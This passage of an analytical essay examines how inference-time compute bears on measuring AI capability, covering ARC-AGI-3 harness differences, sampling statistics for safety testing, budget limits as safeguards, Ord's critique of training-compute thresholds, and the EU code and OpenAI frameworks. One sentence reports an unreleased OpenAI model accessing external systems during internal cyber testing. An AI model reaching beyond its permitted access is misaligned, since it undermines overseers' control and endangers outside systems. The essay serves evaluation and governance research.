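This is strong evidence of latent ability in a finished model. The weights were the same, and the adapter supplied no hints about the games. But the ability depended on the model building on its earlier reasoning, as it does when a chain of thought helps it solve problems with many steps. OpenAI trains its models to work with their reasoning retained, so the Standard harness may also have put Astra in an unfamiliar situation.

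Better models still made a large difference on the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026) and 62.7% for Astra in September. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and attributed the whole gap to the model, but the two scores came from different harnesses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts that companies may use different settings as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly.

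ARC Prize's *Results* has since listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00% on ARC-AGI-3, dated November 17, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% earlier that month. The table has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness, so these scores can't be compared directly with Astra's 62.7%.

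## What each answer implies for counting a budget as capability

Evaluators test AI models partly to find out whether someone could use them to cause serious harm, for example by breaking into well-protected computers. They can't test every budget, so they have to infer what a model would do with more inference-time compute than they gave it. The inferences they can safely make depend on whether extra compute reveals latent ability or creates new ability.

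### If a larger budget only reveals ability

If inference-time compute only reveals latent ability, then the capability belongs to the weights, and a larger budget just gives it more chances to appear. Two users of the same model have access to the same capability, though the one with the smaller budget may never see it.

Heavy sampling is then a good early warning. If a richer user would find a solution within 5,000 attempts, that solution already has some probability on every attempt, and an evaluator who samples enough will probably find it too. The evaluator may even find it before it is useful to anyone, because tests usually have an answer key and users often don't. One good answer among 5,000 is still useful to someone looking for a flaw in a program, who can try each proposed attack on a copy of it. It would help someone looking for a new chemical process much less, because they would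 have to try each proposal in a laboratory.

If inference-time compute reveals latent ability, it is hard to show that a model is safe, because no number of failures proves that the weights lack an ability. An evaluator can only claim that the model is unlikely to succeed within a given number of attempts. That claim specifies a budget, even though this view doesn't count the budget as part of the capability.

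### If training adds ability

If RLVR only sharpens what a base model can already do, a developer could sample the model thousands of times before training it and learn roughly which problems the trained model will solve. Yang's results partly support this, since ProRL solved very few problems that its starting model had missed in every attempt. But this test wouldn't show how much less compute the trained model will need to solve those problems, which can matter as much to a user as whether it can solve them at all.

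If training adds ability, testing the base model can't establish an upper limit even on the range of problems its successors can solve. In the DELTA experiment, a model that had solved no problems in one family solved nearly all of them after training. The improvement came suddenly, so tests during training might not have given much warning either. Developers would need to test again after each stage of training and measure partial progress as well as complete solutions.

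The consequences are more serious when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then train the model further. The check that lets a user pick out a rare success can also supply the reward for RLVR. A user who can tell whether an attack on a program works could therefore train the model to find such attacks, and tests run before the release would measure only what the model could do before that training.

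### If run-time computation adds ability

If a longer chain of thought lets a model do things it can't do in a short one, capability depends on both the model and the budget. It also depends on how the user splits the budget between the length and number of attempts. More attempts help whenever a single attempt has even a small chance of success. But if that chance is practically zero until the attempt reaches some minimum length, more attempts below that length won't help. An evaluator who tests only short attempts may then miss what the model can do with longer ones.

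### Two tasks that look alike in a small test

Suppose a model attempts two tasks whose answers are too hard to guess. On the first, it succeeds on 0.1% of its attempts, whether short or long. On the second, it succeeds 80% of the time if it can write 50,000 tokens in one chain, and never if it has to stop sooner.

| How the evaluator spends the tokens | Total tokens | Rare-success task | Long-chain task |
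|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts of 5,000 tokens | 50,000 | 1% | 0% |
| 5,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens | 25 million | 99.3% | 0% |
| 1 attempt of 50,000 tokens | 50,000 | 0.1% | 80% |

Ten short attempts will almost certainly fail on both tasks in a test. A user with a verifier and enough money for 5,000 attempts will almost certainly solve the first task, and a user who allows one long attempt will probably solve the second. The long attempt uses no more tokens than the ten short attempts combined.

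Real tasks are rarely this clear-cut, but the graph-search experiments came close to the long-chain case.

### How many failures are enough

Even for the rare-success task, ruling out a danger takes far more attempts than a small test allows. Suppose that an evaluator wants 95% confidence that a user with $K$ attempts has less than a chance $q$ of succeeding. If every test attempt fails, the number of test attempts has to be at least

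$$n = K \cdot \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

For $q = 50\%$, this comes to about 4.3 times as many attempts as the user makes. For $q = 10\%$, it is about 28 times as many, or 142,000 attempts to guard against a user who makes 5,000. At $300 per attempt, the limit in Epoch AI's test on the Erdős problems, the user would spend $1.5 million and the evaluator about $43 million.

Evaluators can make fewer attempts per task if they make more assumptions. Ten attempts at each of 100 similar tasks have a 63% chance of producing at least one success when the success rate is 0.1% per attempt, so testing many similar tasks can partly replace making many attempts at one. Evaluators can also test the steps of a task separately. On the earlier 20-step problem, where the model gets each step right half the time, complete solutions are extremely rare, but ten attempts at each step would produce around 100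 correct steps out of 200. Evaluators would then have plenty of warning, provided that they know what the steps are and that success on one doesn't depend much on the others.

When a task needs a long chain of reasoning, evaluators can estimate the token budget by testing smaller versions. If a puzzle with 10 stages takes about 5,000 tokens and one with 20 stages takes about 10,000, a puzzle with 100 stages will probably take about 50,000. The prediction fails if the model loses track partway through, or if the larger puzzle allows a method that the smaller ones don't.

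### Small budgets before large ones

A developer might want to test a model on a small inference budget before anyone uses it on a large one, because a test with a large budget can itself do harm. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research systems after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

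Evaluators could reasonably raise the budget in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look for partial progress at each stage. The long security exercise in the AI Security Institute's study has 32 steps, so evaluators could see models getting further as they used more tokens, even when no model had finished. A test that recorded only whether the model finished would have missed this progress.

But a smooth benchmark curve can hide sudden jumps on individual tasks. If each task has its own minimum chain length and those minimums vary widely, the average score will rise gradually even though the model goes from failure to success abruptly on each one. The curve may predict the average score at the next budget quite well without showing whether the model will succeed there at the one task that worries the evaluator.

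Evaluators also need to check how many tokens the model actually used, because many runs in the institute's study ended well before the limit.

### Limiting budgets as a safeguard

A company that runs a model on its own computers can limit how much each customer uses it. Such limits work much better against the long-chain task than against the rare-success task. If 500 users make ten attempts each, that is 5,000 attempts, and at least one will almost certainly succeed on the rare-success task. None will succeed on the long-chain task if the limit is 5,000 tokens per attempt and users can't continue an earlier attempt.

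Users can often continue a task past a session limit by saving the model's notes and pasting them into a new session. The model may lose some ability this way, as GPT-6 Astra did when it played the ARC-AGI-3 games with only its own notes carried forward. A limit on session length could therefore make a model worse at long tasks without making them impossible.

The company loses this control once the weights are public or stolen. But *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that inference scaling makes theft somewhat less rewarding, because the thief still has to pay to run the model. If running costs make up most of the total, getting the weights for free saves relatively little. By the same reasoning, open-weight models become less useful to ordinary users and somewhat less worrying. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, such as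 obtaining information about biological weapons. That person can afford a very large budget per task, so more models become capable enough for the purpose.

Falling prices also weaken any safeguard that relies on cost. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) calculated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has fallen at a median rate of 73-fold per year. At that rate, a query that costs $100,000 today would cost about $1,400 in a year and about $19 in two. The estimate is very uncertain, since other ways of averaging the same data gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold. It also includes the effect of better models, so the cost of running one fixed set of weights should fall more slowly. But the safeguard still weakens if a newer open-weight model can do the same task for less.

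### Ord's argument about training-compute thresholds

Several laws use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP together with the company's revenue. Such thresholds let regulators leave most models alone, as long as training compute is a good guide to what a model can do.

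Ord argues that inference scaling makes training compute a worse guide to capability. He cites estimates that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve performance about as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pretraining compute. In his example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like a model trained with $10^{27}$ FLOP. Its training compute stays below both legal thresholds, but users get the performance of a model well above them.

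This would be too expensive to do for every query, but Ord expects it to happen first on a few important tasks. He estimates that a model of GPT-4's class is trained on roughly $10^{13}$ tokens and uses roughly 1,000 tokens per answer. Scaling up a single answer 100,000-fold would take 100 million tokens, which by his approximation is only one hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute.

Ord accepts that the gains often stop after a few orders of magnitude, and that getting past that plateau takes a lot of research. He points out that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. This shows that developers are finding ways to use more compute, but not that any one model keeps improving over a 10,000-fold range.

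An earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) described inference scaling as "breaking" the strategy of governing AI through compute thresholds. By October, Ord wrote only that it complicates the strategy. He had added that models trained with a lot of compute also benefit from inference scaling, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold.

Whether training-compute thresholds remain useful depends on what they are for. If inference scaling improves all models by a similar amount, their order stays the same, and a threshold still identifies the most advanced ones. But if regulators want to catch every model that could help someone cause a particular harm, the order doesn't matter, because a model below the threshold may become capable of helping with enough inference compute, even if larger models remain far ahead.

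### Replies to Ord

Ruiloba Portilla's essay is a direct reply. It came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, but the views are the author's own. Ruiloba Portilla compared public benchmark results and found that models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of output tokens, and that scores levelled off as token use increased. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that top performance still requires a lot of training and that thresholds remain useful.

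The estimated exchange rate is compatible with Ord's argument. On GPQA, models trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about $10^{25}$ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (a factor of 25), although the actual factor is about 14. Even with a factor of 25, making up for a thousandfold difference in training compute would take about 16,000 times as much inference compute, close to the 10,000 in Ord's example. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about whether the exchange continues that far.

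The evidence for a plateau is suggestive but indirect, because most of the analysis compares different models that happened to use different numbers of tokens. If a model writes a lot because it is inefficient, its low score doesn't show that an efficient model would stop improving at the same length. Scores on tests like AIME also have to level off as they approach 100%. The number of tokens at which scores peaked generally grew over time, which supports Ord's prediction that developers would move the plateaus to higher token counts.

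How well a small model with a huge token budget can imitate a larger one seems to depend on the task. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the larger used about nine times as much training compute. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. Each estimate rests on just two settings for reasoning effort.

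Ruiloba Portilla also acknowledges that the analysis leaves out repeated sampling with filtering. This is a serious omission, because someone with a verifier and one valuable task would probably use that method. A single run can stop improving while the chance that at least one of many runs succeeds keeps rising.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises a related uncertainty about where the benefits of AI will come from. If they come mainly from wide use, expensive inference will slow them down. But a single $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. As a modest example, Astra solved three of the Erdős problems only in runs that cost more than the original $300 limit.

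The EU's threshold may also cover too many models. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP within a few years, though the rules are meant only for the most advanced ones. Raising the threshold would solve that problem but leave out more of the models that worry Ord.

### What could replace or supplement a threshold

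Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps $10^{24}$ FLOP, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference compute. This fits the evidence that training affects how well a model uses a large budget. MIRI's proposal similarly sets a separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP on post-training. If reinforcement learning can add ability, a separate limit makes sense because a post-training run that is small compared with pretraining would barely change total compute.

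Regulators could instead count inference compute towards the threshold. In the February version of his essay, Ord argues against this because thresholds are supposed to identify dangerous objects, and this one would depend on how people use them. His objection is strongest if capability belongs to the weights. If capability also depends on the budget, a rule based only on the weights misses part of what makes the system dangerous, even if it is convenient to enforce.

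Ord also suggests regulating models according to what they can do in tests with large inference budgets. He thinks the EU's AI Act would allow this but SB 53 would not. Capability tests avoid relying on the weak link between training compute and ability, but they bring back the problems of choosing a budget and interpreting failure.

Developers can also move ability from run-time computation into the weights. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, which repeatedly searched through possible moves before playing and then trained its network to predict the results. The final network reached an estimated rating of 5,185 with search. Without search it reached 3,055, close to the rating of the best human players. The network had started from random weights, so it had learned to do almost immediately much of what once required a search.

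If a similar method works for language models, a large-budget test shows what a later model may do on a small budget. Ord noted in 2025 that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the method successfully for this purpose. The computation would count as training compute, so it could fall under a compute threshold, but he warned that outsiders might not learn about the resulting model until the company released it.

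### Inference budgets in the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in 2025, is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act. The chapter applies to models with systemic risk and treats inference-time compute in several ways. It lists access to computational power among "model affordances" and other sources of risk. Its section on elicitation gives adjusting inference-time compute as one way to avoid underestimating a model. It also lets developers use an increase in inference-time compute as a trigger for further testing.

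This mixture is mostly harmless, since an evaluator has a reason to test large budgets under any of these labels. The label might matter, however, for the rule that lets developers skip independent external testing of a model if it is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Among other conditions, the model's scores on light-weight benchmarks must be no higher than the earlier model's, apart from minor differences, and there must be no known differences in "capabilities, propensities, and safety mitigations" that would materially increase the risk. That list omits affordances. If two models had the same scores in short tests but one improved much more over a long run, a developer who classed the budget as an affordance might argue that this difference isn't relevant. The argument shouldn't succeed, because the condition also excludes models if there are other reasonable grounds to expect a higher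 risk, but it would be harder to make if the code treated capability as a function of the budget.

Signatories to the code promise to match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and to give evaluators enough compute for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. The code doesn't set a number of tokens or attempts, which is sensible because a fixed number would soon be out of date. The promise covers both tasks in the earlier example, at least if evaluators use the compute for long attempts as well as many short ones.

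Matching a single attacker's number of attempts isn't enough, though. If an attacker's budget gives a 50% chance of success, a test with the same budget has a 50% chance of finding nothing. If ten separate groups each have that budget, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. Evaluators can partly compensate because they may have answer keys, expert help and a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The code requires such a version only where appropriate.

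### Budgets in OpenAI's framework and system cards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the levels of dangerous capability at which the company promises stronger safeguards. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. A "tool-augmented model" can reach the "Critical" level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. This definition includes tools but sets no limit on tokens, attempts or money.

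OpenAI considers cost when choosing which dangers to track. One criterion is that the harmful outcome must be new, which includes outcomes people couldn't previously achieve at the same cost. The levels for AI self-improvement also depend, less explicitly, on the amount of inference compute. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable engineering assistant, and that depends partly on how many copies the company can run and for how long.

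OpenAI says it tests models to measure the "full extent" of their capabilities. If the weights fix a model's capabilities, this is a meaningful goal, even if no test can fully achieve it. If capability keeps growing with the budget, there may be no full extent to measure, only the extent up to some budget. OpenAI seems to recognise that its tests can fall short. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which the company treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound can show that a model has reached a given level of capability, but it can't rule that level out.

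OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates whole models. It rates all three versions High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest. This is the cautious choice if a user can make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. It also means OpenAI can set safeguards without guessing each customer's budget in advance. The ratings are less informative where a model falls short of a level, as all three did for AI self-improvement, because readers then need to know how large a budget the testers tried.

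OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". Tools and access are therefore two of the affordances that the ability depends on. Price would be a third condition, since defenders would prepare differently for an attack that costs $500 than for one that costs $5 million.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, unlike its Preparedness Framework, relies on legal thresholds for training compute. In August 2026, eWeek reported that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. The new version could make the capability levels more precise by stating the largest inference budget tested for each one, how the testers divided it between long runs and repeated attempts, and what verifier they used.
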